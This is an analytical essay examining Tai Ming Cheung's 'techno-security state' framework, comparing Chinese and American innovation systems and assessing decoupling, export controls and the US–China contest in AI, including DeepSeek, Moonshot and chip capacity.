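# Tai Ming Cheung on China's techno-security state and the US–China contest in AI

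## Who Tai Ming Cheung is and how he compares the two systems

Tai Ming Cheung is a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies how China joins technology, industry and military power. Before becoming an academic, he lived in Hong Kong, China and Japan from the mid-1980s to 2002, where he reported for the *Far Eastern Economic Review* and then worked as a political and business risk consultant for PricewaterhouseCoopers and other firms. He holds a doctorate in war studies from King's College London. In 2012 he became director of the UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a research network that spans the University of California's campuses and two national laboratories. IGCC's profile *Tai Ming Cheung* now lists him as co-director. His first book, according to The Wire China's *Tai Ming Cheung on Xi Jinping's Militarization of China* (2025),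 looked at the Chinese military's business ventures in the 1990s. *Fortifying China* (2009) covered the defence industry, and *Innovate to Dominate* (2022) covered the whole apparatus that Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has built around technology and security.

Cheung worked on that last book for about a decade. In *Innovate to Dominate*, a question-and-answer piece from UC San Diego, he recalled that when he began, in the late 2000s, the United States still regarded China as a partner in technology and economic development. By the time he finished, it saw China as a competitor, even a threat. He wanted one framework to connect innovation, military development, economic competitiveness and the nature of the state.

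### The techno-security state

The central term of that framework is the techno-security state. *China and the U.S. Compete for Global Techno-Security Dominance*, a policy brief from July 2022 (Cheung, 2022), defines it as an "innovation-centered, security-maximizing regime" that gives priority to technological, defence and national security capabilities. States are pushed in this direction when their leaders see serious threats and when domestic coalitions that favour security have a lot of political influence. By this definition, the United States has a techno-security state too. In *Will China Become the World's Technology and Security Superpower?*, a podcast interview from the same month, Cheung (2022) says Russia also has one.

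In the interview, Cheung estimated that the Chinese techno-security state makes up less than 10 percent of the country's economic output, counting state funding, financial investment, the defence industry and sectors with both civilian and military uses. He gave the figure to warn against treating China as a "techno-security monster". His examples of dual-use sectors were aviation, shipbuilding and space, so the estimate is a poor guide to the size of Chinese AI.

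The rivalry between the two countries extends to trade, diplomacy and much else, but Cheung thinks the battle lines are clearest where economics, technology and national security meet. He asserts this in the brief more than he argues for it, but he gives some of the reasoning elsewhere. In *Inside China's Techno-Security State*, Cheung (2022) describes how Xi made security at least as high a priority as economic development. On the American side, he points to the 2017 National Security Strategy, in which the first Trump administration put great power competition at the centre of policy. Once both governments think this way, they value a better satellite or a faster computer as both a product and a military asset. Cheung told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the fusion of technology, military security and economic development lies "at the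 heart" of the competition (*Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, 2023).

### Five factors

To compare the two states Cheung uses five factors, which he draws from a small literature on technology and state-building by Etel Solingen, Richard Samuels, Aaron Friedberg and Linda Weiss. (Friedberg, whose book on the Cold War has "America's Anti-Statism" in its subtitle, was a member of the commission when Cheung testified in 2023.)

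| Factor | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Threat perception | An early spur: the United States has ranked as a major threat since the late 1990s | A late spur: Washington took China seriously only in the 2010s |
| Coordination | Centralized and top-down | Decentralized and bottom-up, through several agencies |
| Governance regime | Controlled interdependence, with moves towards steered interdependence | Governed interdependence |
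| Hybridization | Early stage, with the public sector dominant | Mature |
| Techno-nationalist strategy | Dependence on foreign technology, with self-reliance as the goal | Primacy: a strong base at home and exports abroad |

Threat perception comes first because, in Cheung's account, it drives the other factors. The clearest Chinese case is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, Cheung (2025) traces the 995 programme directly to the bombing. This crash weapons programme began work on anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic systems, anti-satellite weapons and stealthy fighters. Americans meanwhile judged Chinese capabilities to be far behind, and after September 2001 they were fighting the war on terror. Cheung is imprecise about when this changed. In one place in the 2022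 brief, he says Washington moved China to the top of its threat list in 2014, with a Pentagon programme called the Third Offset Strategy. In another, he says Washington was slow to see China as a serious concern until the late 2010s.

Cheung thinks China's record is strongest on coordination. He calls the Chinese method selective authoritarian mobilization: the top leadership picks a small number of projects, takes charge of them, and pulls in the best people and institutions from across the country. This method produced China's nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles, crewed spaceflight and high-performance computers, but it can handle only a limited number of priorities at once. In the 2025 report, Cheung replaces "selective" with "strong", arguing that a richer and more threatened China no longer confines itself to a handful of programmes. This changes the theory substantially, because selectivity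 had limited the model to a few projects.

Unlike China, the United States coordinates through agencies that each have their own mission. In 2022 Cheung wrote that these agencies "coordinate closely together". By 2025 he was complaining of "endemic bureaucratic fragmentation". The later remark concerns science policy as a whole, which may explain some of the difference, but the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

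### Three kinds of interdependence

The governance regime is how a state gets companies and research institutes to do what it wants. China has traditionally used controlled interdependence, in which state and party agencies issue orders and punish those who fall short. The practice grew out of Maoist central planning, and it persists because the state still owns most of the sector. Christian Curriden, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, testified alongside Cheung before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He described how China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), posts uniformed officers to particular factories and institutes to monitor production and watch the tests so that nobody fudges the results.

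Since the start of the century Beijing has also tried less direct control, setting broad directions and working with market mechanisms. Cheung calls this steered interdependence, drawing on the economist Barry Naughton's idea of "grand steerage". Cheung's example is the New Whole-of-Nation System, a way of organizing and funding priority technology projects that the authorities began to roll out at the end of the 2010s. In a change from the old method, the managers of the Chang'e 4 lunar mission took research bids from institutions outside the aerospace industry. Defence firms now also raise money by listing assets on the stock market, and government guidance funds bring in private investors. In his 2023 testimony Cheung estimated that these two channels brought in the equivalent of 20 to 25 percent of China's official defence budget. In 2022 he was unsure whether the experiment would last,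 because the 2021 regulatory crackdown on Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance looked like a return to direct control.

Cheung calls the American regime governed interdependence. The state makes the work worthwhile for private firms, for instance by sharing the costs, so the government gets what it needs and the firm profits without bearing all the risk. At the 2023 hearing, Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security described a case that fits, though she did not use Cheung's term. Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that experiments with new technology, has relied on contractors who own and operate the equipment, which gets maritime surveillance into the field faster.

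### Military-civil fusion and the other contrasts

Hybridization is the merging of public with private institutions and of civilian with military ones. The United States is far along, with federally funded research centres, "public interest" firms, and consortia that join companies, universities and government bodies. China pursues hybridization through military-civil fusion, the policy of joining civilian and military technology, industry and finance into one system that can serve both needs. The policy was a mid-level concern until Xi made it a national priority in 2015. A commission headed by Xi was set up to run it in January 2017, and the leadership approved a formal strategy in March 2018 but did not publish it. The party also wrote the policy into its constitution.

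Decades of separation between the civilian and defence economies stand in the way of fusion, and in 2022 Cheung thought it had so far had little effect. Curriden gave a similar assessment in testimony the next year, saying that the policy had brought some competition into the supply of components and services, but little into the building of whole weapon systems, which state-owned near-monopolies still dominated. The term has become less common. The 2021 five-year plan did not use it, and in 2023 Xi put forward a broader idea that Cheung shortens to national strategic integration, which focuses on the most strategic parts of the economy, the military and the security services.

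The last factor, techno-nationalist strategy, concerns how a state deals with other countries' technology. Cheung calls the Chinese position "techno-nationalist dependence" because China, though it seeks self-reliance, caught up through an absorption-based model. It acquired foreign technology and know-how, then adapted and improved them. This was cheap and safe, whereas original domestic innovation rests on basic research, is slow and may fail. He therefore expected China to keep absorbing foreign technology for a long time while it learned to invent. He calls the American position "primacy". The United States led for so long that it had little interest in other countries' technology. Officials still limit what they share with Canada, Britain and Australia, even though the American share of world research spending has shrunk and the country needs partners more than before.

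Cheung sums up these contrasts as statist against anti-statist, but he warns that the divide is "not completely black and white". Strong forces in the United States have always wanted the government to have a say in technology, and they have often got their way. In China pro-market forces have gained ground, though less in the security sector than in the rest of the economy. The two systems differ a great deal, but they overlap more than Cheung acknowledges. Steered interdependence is a mixture of state and market, and on hybridization China is trying to move towards the American arrangement. Cheung reports that Beijing wants its fusion system to be as extensive as the American one within a decade or so, and Kania told the commission that American practice, as Beijing understands it, inspired many parts of the policy.

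### What is at stake

Cheung describes the United States and China as competing to lead the global technological and security order. If that order splits, each side will have to find partners and build its own alliances. The United States has an advantage because it helped create the existing order, while new technologies give China an opportunity.

He compares the contest with the Cold War. The United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union economically and technologically, but its lead over China in wealth, skilled people and technology is much narrower. In the Cheung interview, he added that the Soviet model had fundamental weaknesses, some of which China has softened. He judged the United States still clearly ahead at the time but called the long-run result "up for grabs".

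How dangerous the contest becomes depends partly on how Beijing sees the United States, and Cheung stresses the difference between an "opponent" and an "enemy". Chinese military planners work from a classified document, the Military Strategic Guidelines, that identifies a "strategic opponent". In written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2023, Cheung said that the United States was the principal enemy from the 1950s to the early 1960s, and that the Soviet Union then took its place until the end of the 1970s. The military has not publicly named any country since the 1980s, but he said some internal writings suggest that the United States became the principal strategic opponent, "not enemy", in the 2000s.

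Commissioner Robin Cleveland asked why the designation mattered. Cheung replied that a state that names an enemy concentrates on war-fighting capabilities and prepares for war, whereas an opponent is less threatening and the state can still find ways to work with it. He added that Xi had in recent months "pretty much identified" the United States as China's adversary, and that when the leader sets such a tone, it filters down through the system.

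Cheung's answer is plausible, but it has two gaps. He first put "potential adversary" on the milder side of the line, together with "opponent", and then treated Xi's talk of an adversary as a step towards "enemy", so it is not clear that Beijing had crossed the line he drew. Cleveland saw the other gap and wanted to know how the shift had shown up in spending or equipment. She said she would follow up in writing. The published record lists written answers from four witnesses, but none from Cheung.

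### Where AI comes in

The July 2022 brief is an excerpt from *Innovate to Dominate*, which came out the following month. Both predate the American controls on advanced chips of October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT that November. The brief mentions artificial intelligence by name only once, in a box on the risks of decoupling (the deliberate cutting of technological and economic ties). Cheung lists it there with 5G, quantum technology, cybersecurity, clean energy and biotechnology as emerging fields where he sees a chance for China to claim leadership. He gives no AI example for any of the five factors, so anyone who applies them to AI companies is extending his argument.

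His other remarks on AI from these years are brief. In the July 2022 interview, he said China was advancing in AI, though more in its ability to use information than in the technology itself. In the 2023 testimony, he mentions AI under "intelligenization", the Chinese term for a future kind of warfare that relies on AI, big data and autonomous weapons, and in a list of fields for joint civil and military development. In the 2025 report, he names AI, along with semiconductors and quantum information, among the most obvious candidates for national strategic integration. He also relays an argument by Chinese analysts that AI is too complex to hand to a single research institute, as planners once did with nuclear weapons, and needs large teams from many industries.

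## Can China's state-led model overtake the United States?

In July 2022, Cheung judged the American techno-security state to be "much stronger and more innovative than its Chinese counterpart". But he thought its lead was steadily eroding because of institutional sclerosis in the United States, global technological change, and the pace of China's own effort. He expected the gap to keep shrinking even if Washington fixed the worst faults in its system, though such fixes would keep the United States ahead. China had been gaining ground under Xi, but it would need "even more significant structural changes" to reach parity or take the lead.

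This conditional forecast depends on why China would need to change its system to lead, when that system has worked so well for catching up.

### From catching up to leading

Cheung's reasoning, which he spreads over the 2022 brief and his testimony of April 2023, comes down to four steps:

1. Mobilization from the top works for a small number of chosen projects.
2. Absorbing foreign technology lets a latecomer catch up quickly.
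3. A country at the frontier has much less left to absorb, so it needs original innovation.
4. Original innovation on a large scale requires China to move from controlled to steered interdependence, and to carry hybridization through.

The record supports the first two steps well. In the 1990s the Chinese defence industry could produce only outdated weapons derived from foreign ones. By the late 2010s it excelled in some areas, producing stealth fighters and large aircraft carriers.

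The third step is harder to assess, because "original" can mean either developed without foreign technology or new to the world. In his 2025 report, Cheung notes that most Chinese science under Mao copied foreign designs, while the nuclear, missile and satellite programmes had to invent because they could not get foreign technology. He calls this original innovation, and it took place under direct party command. But American and Soviet engineers had already built all of these things, so Chinese scientists knew what to make and had to work out how. To overtake the United States, China needs inventions that are new to the world, and the Maoist programmes are little evidence of its ability to produce them. Even the inventions those programmes did produce stayed largely in the laboratory, and few weapons reached production.

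On the fourth step, the 2022 brief calls looser control "essential" and full hybridization "vital", but says little about how either produces inventions. The two may also conflict. At the 2023 hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Friedberg asked whether China would make its private companies less innovative by drawing them into the military system. Kania agreed it was a hazard. She had once thought the party wanted to harness its "golden geese" without strangling them, but had since concluded that it would strangle some to frighten the others. She still expected enough companies to keep competing. If Friedberg's worry is right, more hybridization could reduce the freedom that steered interdependence is supposed to bring.

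### Can the state pick winners early?

Cheung did make one claim in 2022 that favours more state direction. He wrote that early state intervention can be "more effective and decisive" than market support from below in the race for emerging core technologies. He gave no example, and the claim is in tension with his statement in the same brief that top-down coordination can manage only "a select number" of projects. Each of the six emerging fields in which he thought China might lead contains many competing lines of research, so a state that intervenes early and can back only a few must choose when it knows least about which will work.

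The seriousness of this problem depends on what causes the limit, which Cheung has explained in different ways. In 2022 he called it an intentional part of the design. In 2023 he told the commission that Xi, who is closely involved in weapons development, "has to be very, very selective", while the armed services fight among themselves over the remaining priorities. In 2025 he traced the original selectivity to the poverty of the 1950s. Growing wealth removes only the last of these limits and does not give Xi more time than Mao had.

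There is some evidence that the state can now make progress on many technologies at once. Cheung reports that in 2018 a newspaper close to the science ministry listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies that other countries controlled, and that Chinese media counted only 14 remaining in 2023. Even if we accept the count, it is only evidence that China can catch up, because foreign companies already made every item on the list.

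Driverless taxis are a better case for early intervention. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, discusses them in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). Existing traffic law did not provide for cars without drivers, so companies could not proceed until governments acted. Chinese regulators set up test zones and gradually wrote rules on liability and insurance. By March 2026 robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while six American cities had commercial services, even though the American company Waymo had started years earlier.

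In that case the state cleared a legal obstacle for a technology that engineers had already identified. In the same forum Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, argues that the state can do little more to speed up research on advanced chips, and that it can help more by making better use of the computers China already has. She adds that local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often with no regard for demand. So Cheung's claim holds up best when the task is clear and the obstacle is law or coordination, and much less well when nobody yet knows what to build.

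### Missions requirements and inventions requirements

Cheung drew a similar distinction at the 2023 hearing. Commissioner Randall Schriver had asked how good the Chinese military was at deciding what equipment it needed. Curriden replied that in most areas it had looked at what the American military had and ordered the same. For instance, Chinese planners knew that a fifth-generation fighter should be stealthy because the Americans had already worked that out.

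Cheung then distinguished two kinds of requirements. "Missions requirements" are what the armed forces need to meet known threats with available technology. He thought the People's Liberation Army did "a pretty good job" of these. "Inventions requirements" concern emerging technologies, where planners must choose what to pursue before anyone knows where the research will lead. A successful invention later gives rise to a missions requirement. Cheung considered China weaker at inventions requirements because it is good at applied work but less good at the basic research that helps define long-term goals. He said these requirements will matter more as the country moves away from absorption.

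Curriden's answer includes a partial counterexample, which is that China has surpassed the United States in anti-ship ballistic missiles and hypersonic missiles. He attributed this to having a clear task, since China had wanted to disrupt American naval operations in the Indo-Pacific for at least 25 years. A mission requirement can therefore lead to weapons that no other country has. If the problem is specific enough, China may be able to overtake the United States in particular fields without becoming much better at open-ended research.

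The second weakness Cheung saw was in moving research from the laboratory to the market. Chinese defence sources put the country's commercialization rate, the proportion of research that ends up in output, at 10 to 15 percent, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the United States and other advanced countries. Cheung called the figures questionable but considered the problem "one of the big Achilles heels" of the system. Kania objected that commercialization varies by sector, and cited drones, missiles and shipbuilding as fields in which China puts technology into use very well.

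### What the research budget shows

*Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization* (Cheung, 2023), written testimony for the same hearing, gives figures for the shift to original innovation. The 14th Five-Year Plan called for basic research to rise from about 6 percent of national research spending at the end of 2020 to 8 percent by 2025. The share was 17 percent in the United States and 13 percent in Japan in 2017, and 21 percent in France in 2016. Cheung noted that China would still be at around half the level of such countries, but that its spending could double by the mid-2020s.

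The plan also called for total research spending to grow by 7 percent a year, or about 40 percent over five years. With basic research's share of the total rising from 6 to 8 percent, spending on it would grow by about 87 percent, a little short of doubling.

The National Bureau of Statistics' *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026), the official communiqué on research spending, puts basic research at 283.46 billion yuan out of 3.93 trillion in 2025, or 7.21 percent. China missed the 8 percent target by about 31 billion yuan. But total spending grew much faster than planned. It was 2.44 trillion yuan in 2020, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026).

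| | Plan, 2020 to 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total research spending | 1.40-fold (7% a year) | 1.61-fold (10% a year) |
| Basic research share in 2025 | 8% | 7.21% |
| Growth in basic research outlays | 1.87-fold | About 1.9-fold |

The near-doubling of basic research spending that Cheung described did happen, but more because China spent more on all kinds of research than because it gave basic research a larger share. Experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products and processes, still took 81.5 percent of the money in 2025. The basic research share rose by 0.33 percentage points that year. At that rate, it would take about 30 years to reach the share the United States had in 2017.

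The share can mislead, however, because a small part of a very large budget still pays for many laboratories. China ranks second in the world in total basic research funding, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). I therefore read the figures as support for Cheung's view that China is building a capacity for original innovation, and as evidence that its system as a whole is still weighted heavily towards development.

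There is no official figure for military research, so Cheung had to estimate it. He began with a study by Sun Yutao and Cong Cao of the 2011 accounts of 71 central government agencies, which together made up 44 percent of central spending on science and technology. Eight security-related agencies disclosed nothing, and Cheung inferred that they had spent the other 56 percent, about 110 billion renminbi. That was about 18 percent of the year's defence budget of 601 billion. He concluded that defence research was probably equivalent to a share of the defence budget in the "mid-10s", a little above the American level.

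The inference depends on the whole remainder belonging to those eight agencies and most of it going on defence, although the agencies included the Ministry of State Security and the body that protects state secrets. The 18 percent is also not a share of the defence budget, since China pays for most of this research from other parts of the state budget. The data predate Xi's leadership. The estimate gives a rough order of magnitude for 2011, but it cannot show whether China's military research effort is now overtaking the American one.

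### A more confident forecast

By November 2025 Cheung rated China's chances higher. He wrote that if Washington kept cutting research funding and weakening top US universities, China might catch up in strategic technology and begin to pull ahead "sooner rather than later". He also described a two-pronged system of original innovation alongside absorption. On this account, China can keep copying where it is behind and try to invent where it is not, which makes the third step of his argument less demanding.

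The fourth step is harder to defend. In 2022 Cheung called looser control essential, but in his 2025 report he describes tighter control. He writes that a Central Science and Technology Commission, set up under the party in 2023, has brought the system "almost full circle back to its Cold War origins". The state has also organized two dozen innovation consortia in strategic and future industries, led by state-owned enterprises and with private companies among the members. China has thus moved away from one of his conditions, yet his forecast for it has improved. Either that condition was less essential than he thought, or his forecast improved mainly because of American decline. The second explanation fits his text better, because he explicitly ties "sooner rather than later" to the American cuts.

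### DeepSeek and Moonshot as a test

Cheung built this argument mainly on weapons and space programmes, and the conclusions drawn here about AI companies are not his.

DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, surprised the industry in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok judged R1 and DeepSeek's V3 to be on a par with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o at a small fraction of the price. Moonshot, also private, has since produced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model with downloadable weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American model with downloadable weights was about six months behind.

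Three months is a very short lag, and anyone who thought in 2022 that Chinese AI companies would fall far behind was wrong. The figure is an inexact measure of the gap between the two countries because it leaves out unreleased models. More importantly for Cheung's argument, it measures how quickly China follows, and a country that was superb at absorbing others' technology but incapable of original innovation could stay three months behind indefinitely.

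DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks the company is more than a fast follower. *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* (Sun, 2025) quotes him as saying that it entered the American game "as an innovator with an original contribution, not as followers". But the Shanghai newspaper Liberation Daily, in an admiring interview with the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, put its discussion of DeepSeek under the heading "Going from 1 to 100". In Chinese debates about innovation, that means developing what someone has already invented, while going from 0 to 1 means inventing something. In Cheung's terms, R1 looks closer to a missions requirement, because OpenAI had already shown with o1 that a reasoning model was worth building. DeepSeek therefore knew what to aim at, even if it found new ways to get there.

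Whether the two companies are evidence for or against a state-led model depends on which model we mean. They are evidence against the idea that China needs selective authoritarian mobilization to compete in AI. DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund, and he kept a very low profile until January 2025, when he appeared with officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates at a symposium on government policy, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

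They fit steered interdependence much better. Cheng (2025) found that local governments align AI companies with Beijing's objectives mainly through financial support, contrary to the common assumption that they rely on command. The 15th Five-Year Plan goes in the same direction. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, and promises leading companies "greater autonomy" over technical routes, partners and spending in state-funded projects. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees this as an admission that Chinese companies still make too little use of discoveries from state universities and institutes.

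Cheung said China needed this change, so the success of private AI companies supports his analysis. It is weaker support for the claim that China has a superior model of its own, because paying private firms to pursue public goals is close to the American regime, which he calls governed interdependence.

The change could also be reversed. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how Beijing sees its own technological and economic position. The 2021 crackdown on technology companies had already made Cheung doubt that looser methods would last. The success of companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot could weaken the conditions that helped them if it persuades Beijing that tighter control is safe.

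### Is China in an innovation race at all?

Cheung assumes throughout that China and the United States are competing to innovate. In July 2025, Emily de La Bruyère, a China analyst who co-founded the consultancy Horizon Advisory, denied that China is running an innovation race. If she is right, China's weakness in basic research and invention matters much less, because Beijing does not need to win at invention to get what it wants.

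Some of the evidence fits her view. China spends four-fifths of its research money on development. Its "AI+" programme aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, observes that Chinese officials have steered companies towards applying present-day AI more than towards artificial general intelligence. Bruegel's *China's aim to surpass US technological power is the key to understanding* (2026) also finds that Chinese companies have so far done better at applied technologies.

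But Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reads the plan as a bid to become the world's dominant technological power, which will require China to lead at the frontier. In a 2024 speech that Cheung cites, Xi said that a strong country must "continuously produce major original and disruptive science and technology achievements". Spending has begun to shift toward this goal, with basic research spending growing by 13.3 percent in 2025, against 8.2 percent for research as a whole. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that China is not in the race.

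A weaker claim is more plausible, namely that China is trying to innovate but expects to gain more from using technology widely than from inventing it first. Cheung could accept much of this, since in 2022 he already thought China's progress in AI lay more in using information than in the technology itself. But if it is right, the missed target for basic research is a minor setback, and Beijing has more reason to worry about the 10 to 15 percent commercialization rate in its defence sector.

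## What decoupling and export controls gain and cost

If China still needs foreign technology while it learns to invent, the United States can try to cut off the supply. In a one-page box in his July 2022 brief, Cheung wrote that an American-led decoupling would put the "long-term viability" of China's techno-nationalist ambitions in grave doubt. He wrote this before the chip controls of October 2022, so he was forecasting the effects of decoupling in general.

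### Who loses more

The argument in the box has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outside security, in the economy and in academic life, decoupling is costly to both countries.
2. Within the techno-security sphere, China clearly benefits from access to advanced American technology and knowledge.
3. The United States gets only mixed benefits from the same relationship.
4. Therefore, a break would hurt the American techno-security state far less than the Chinese one.

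The first premise is the least controversial. Cheung cites a 2021 study by the US Chamber of Commerce and the Rhodium Group, a research firm. In his podcast interview that month, he said Americans would face higher prices and a narrower choice of products, and would be unable to buy the best phones if Chinese companies made them. The second premise rests on China's long record of absorbing foreign technology. The third is poorly supported. Cheung does not say which benefits the United States gets or what offsets them, so we cannot tell how large the asymmetry is.

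The conclusion is also only about relative losses. A country can lose less than its rival and still end up worse off than before. That may be worth accepting for missiles, which matter mainly in comparison with the other side's, but it isn't for phones. Cheung therefore has to distinguish between the two spheres, because the asymmetry is a reason to decouple only where relative position matters a great deal.

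The line is hard to maintain, however. Cheung notes that the two techno-security systems had few dealings with each other even before relations soured in the late 2010s, because both governments tightly restricted such dealings. If so, there were few direct ties left to cut. Much of what China's techno-security state absorbed must have come by other routes, such as ordinary trade, universities, theft and third countries. Decoupling does little to stop theft or Russian sales. It can close the commercial and academic routes, but by the first premise, doing so hurts both countries. Most of that trade is also harmless, if Cheung is right that the techno-security state is only a small part of the Chinese economy.

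### A divided technological order

Cheung thought decoupling would be only the "opening gambit". The United States and China would then compete for partners in a "bifurcated" technological order. The United States would be ahead because it helped design the existing order, while China would look for its opening in emerging fields such as AI. He thought neither country would easily put together a winning coalition. In the interview he expected a less complete split, a "partial de-coupling" in which other countries increasingly have to pick sides.

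A country that wants to cut off its rival needs partners from the start, so Cheung's sequence of decoupling first and coalition-building second is doubtful. Kania told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2023 that unilateral measures would not have the intended effect if Beijing could find the same technology elsewhere. At the same hearing, Kevin Pollpeter of the Center for Naval Analyses gave the example of space technology. In 1999 Congress barred Chinese rockets from launching satellites with American components, and in 2011 it ended most contact between NASA and China. China became a world leader in space and missile technology anyway. Pollpeter attributed this partly to the willingness of other states, above all Russia, to share technology, and partly to gaps in American enforcement.

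*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from the longer record of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom's controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies.

China has its own trouble with partners. *Dr. Cheung discusses China's techno-security state in the Department's guest lecture* (Snyder, 2025) is a student's account of a talk Cheung gave at Baylor University in April 2025. Snyder reports that Cheung called China's relationship with Russia an "opportunistic entente", declined to call it an alliance, and thought Russia could offer China little technologically or economically. Snyder concludes that China lacks a strong alliance structure. The American head start in alliances that Cheung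 described in 2022 seems to have lasted.

### The fear of being "strangled"

But in April 2023, six months after the chip controls, Cheung told the commission that China was building a home-grown innovation system partly because it feared being "strangled", as the Chinese put it, by export controls and sanctions. In his written testimony, Cheung added that the defence sector had "likely" turned to basic research much earlier than the civilian sector, because it had faced Western sanctions and export controls since the end of the 1980s.

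Curriden told the commission that, under this pressure, Chinese officials identify what the country still imports, down to the parts of a jet engine, and ask how to make each item at home. Some of the answers come from Chinese companies and institutes, but for jet engines, many have come from theft. So a country that loses access to a technology may find another way to copy it rather than invent its own.

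The defence sector is the best test of the claim because it has been under sanctions the longest, and the result is mixed. Sanctions did not produce a surge of invention in the 1990s, when by Cheung's account the sector was in "spiraling decline". It recovered after the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing, with a crash programme and far more money, and Cheung attributes much of its progress since then to absorbing foreign technology. The sanctions also left Russia as a large supplier. Cheung told the commission that a special body under the Central Military Commission has handled arms and technology cooperation with Russia since the early 1990s. Carolyn Bartholomew, who co-chaired the hearing, noted that despite its success with hypersonic weapons, China still struggled to make high-performance fighter engines and submarine propulsion more than 30 years after the sanctions began.

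This history suggests that sanctions can delay a country's progress in the hardest technologies for a long time. It is weaker evidence that sanctions cause innovation, because money, fear of American attack and Russian help all came in the same years.

### Short run or long run?

Cheung's two claims seem to conflict. In 2022 he thought decoupling would endanger China's ambitions, but in 2023 he thought fear of it was pushing China towards the kind of innovation it needs in order to lead.

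The forecast in Cheung's 2022 box is explicitly about the long term, so the conflict cannot be resolved by saying he meant that controls hurt China in the short run and help it in the long run. Pollpeter said something close to this, that efforts to isolate China may have worked over the short to medium term but had worked less well over the long term. Kania worried that restrictions on semiconductors would drive Beijing to put more resources into overcoming its dependence.

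The claims are better read as being about different things, because controls give China more reason to invent but fewer resources to do it with. A table in Cheung's 2022 brief lists the absorptive model among China's strengths and dependence on foreign technology among its weaknesses. Decoupling targets both, so China has to attempt original innovation without absorption to fall back on, and it may fail even though it will try harder.

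The two claims are then compatible, but we can no longer tell from them who gains. That depends on how much a field needs foreign inputs and how long the controls hold. Cheung has not said which effect he thinks is larger. The 2023 hearing was about export controls, but in the discussion after his opening statement he spoke about commercialization, defence budgets and the need for research centres on China, and never said whether the controls were worthwhile.

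### Curriden and Kania on restricting too much

The other two witnesses on his panel did address the cost. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had asked whether American venture capital was inadvertently funding AI for the Chinese military. Kania wanted more screening of such investments, since even mainly civilian AI companies do some work for the PLA, including in language processing. Curriden then pointed out that many restrictions "also have costs for American companies". He wanted the commission to weigh those costs against the benefits, though he did not oppose tighter controls.

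Commissioner Michael Wessel complained that Americans were still publishing basic AI research that China could harvest. Curriden warned against killing off American innovation. He would rather have China behind and stealing from the United States than have the United States behind and stealing from China. He would restrict technologies with no civilian use, such as stealth, but found dual-use technologies a harder question. Kania agreed that openness was a great American advantage. She said that much of the published research in AI and quantum science is early-stage, and that excessive restrictions could do more harm than good. She did not want Washington to repeat Beijing's mistake of stifling its own system.

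A year earlier, the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022) had raised the same worry, judging Washington more likely to do too much than too little.

These are good arguments for leaving research open, but they don't automatically apply to chips. Anyone can copy a published idea, and Curriden noted that many fundamental advances in AI are public anyway, so the advantage goes to whoever can turn them into military capabilities. An advanced chip, however, is a physical product that few companies can make. Kania's concern about chips was that controls would lead China to learn to do without American ones. It is unclear how much she thought the controls achieved in the meantime, because in a single answer she spoke of both "a lot of near-term pain" and "limited near-term to mid-term impacts". The controls may gain the United States valuable time if the pain is severe,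 but if the impact is limited, they make China more self-reliant for little benefit.

### AI on both sides of the line

Cheung did not apply the asymmetry argument to AI, and it does not fit AI easily, because the same servers can train a shopping assistant or a system for picking targets. ITIF, a Washington think tank, tries to keep a similar distinction based on who the buyer is. Its *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) argues that the United States is right to stop sales of advanced AI technology to the Chinese military but wrong to cut American companies off from the whole Chinese market. But if mainly civilian AI companies also work for the PLA, as Kania said, a seller cannot know who will end up using a chip's output.

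Cheung himself seems to have moved away from that distinction. In his 2025 lecture, according to Snyder, he described a rivalry without distinct boundaries between economic security, national security and innovation. To work out who loses in AI, we therefore have to look at what each country gets from the other, because we cannot infer the answer by assigning the technology to one sphere.

### What China loses: computing power

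The second premise holds up well for chips. A speaker at CFR's *Media Briefing Future US Chip Controls Global Tech Race* said that developing leading AI takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and that China is poor at making them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so power is not the obstacle, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

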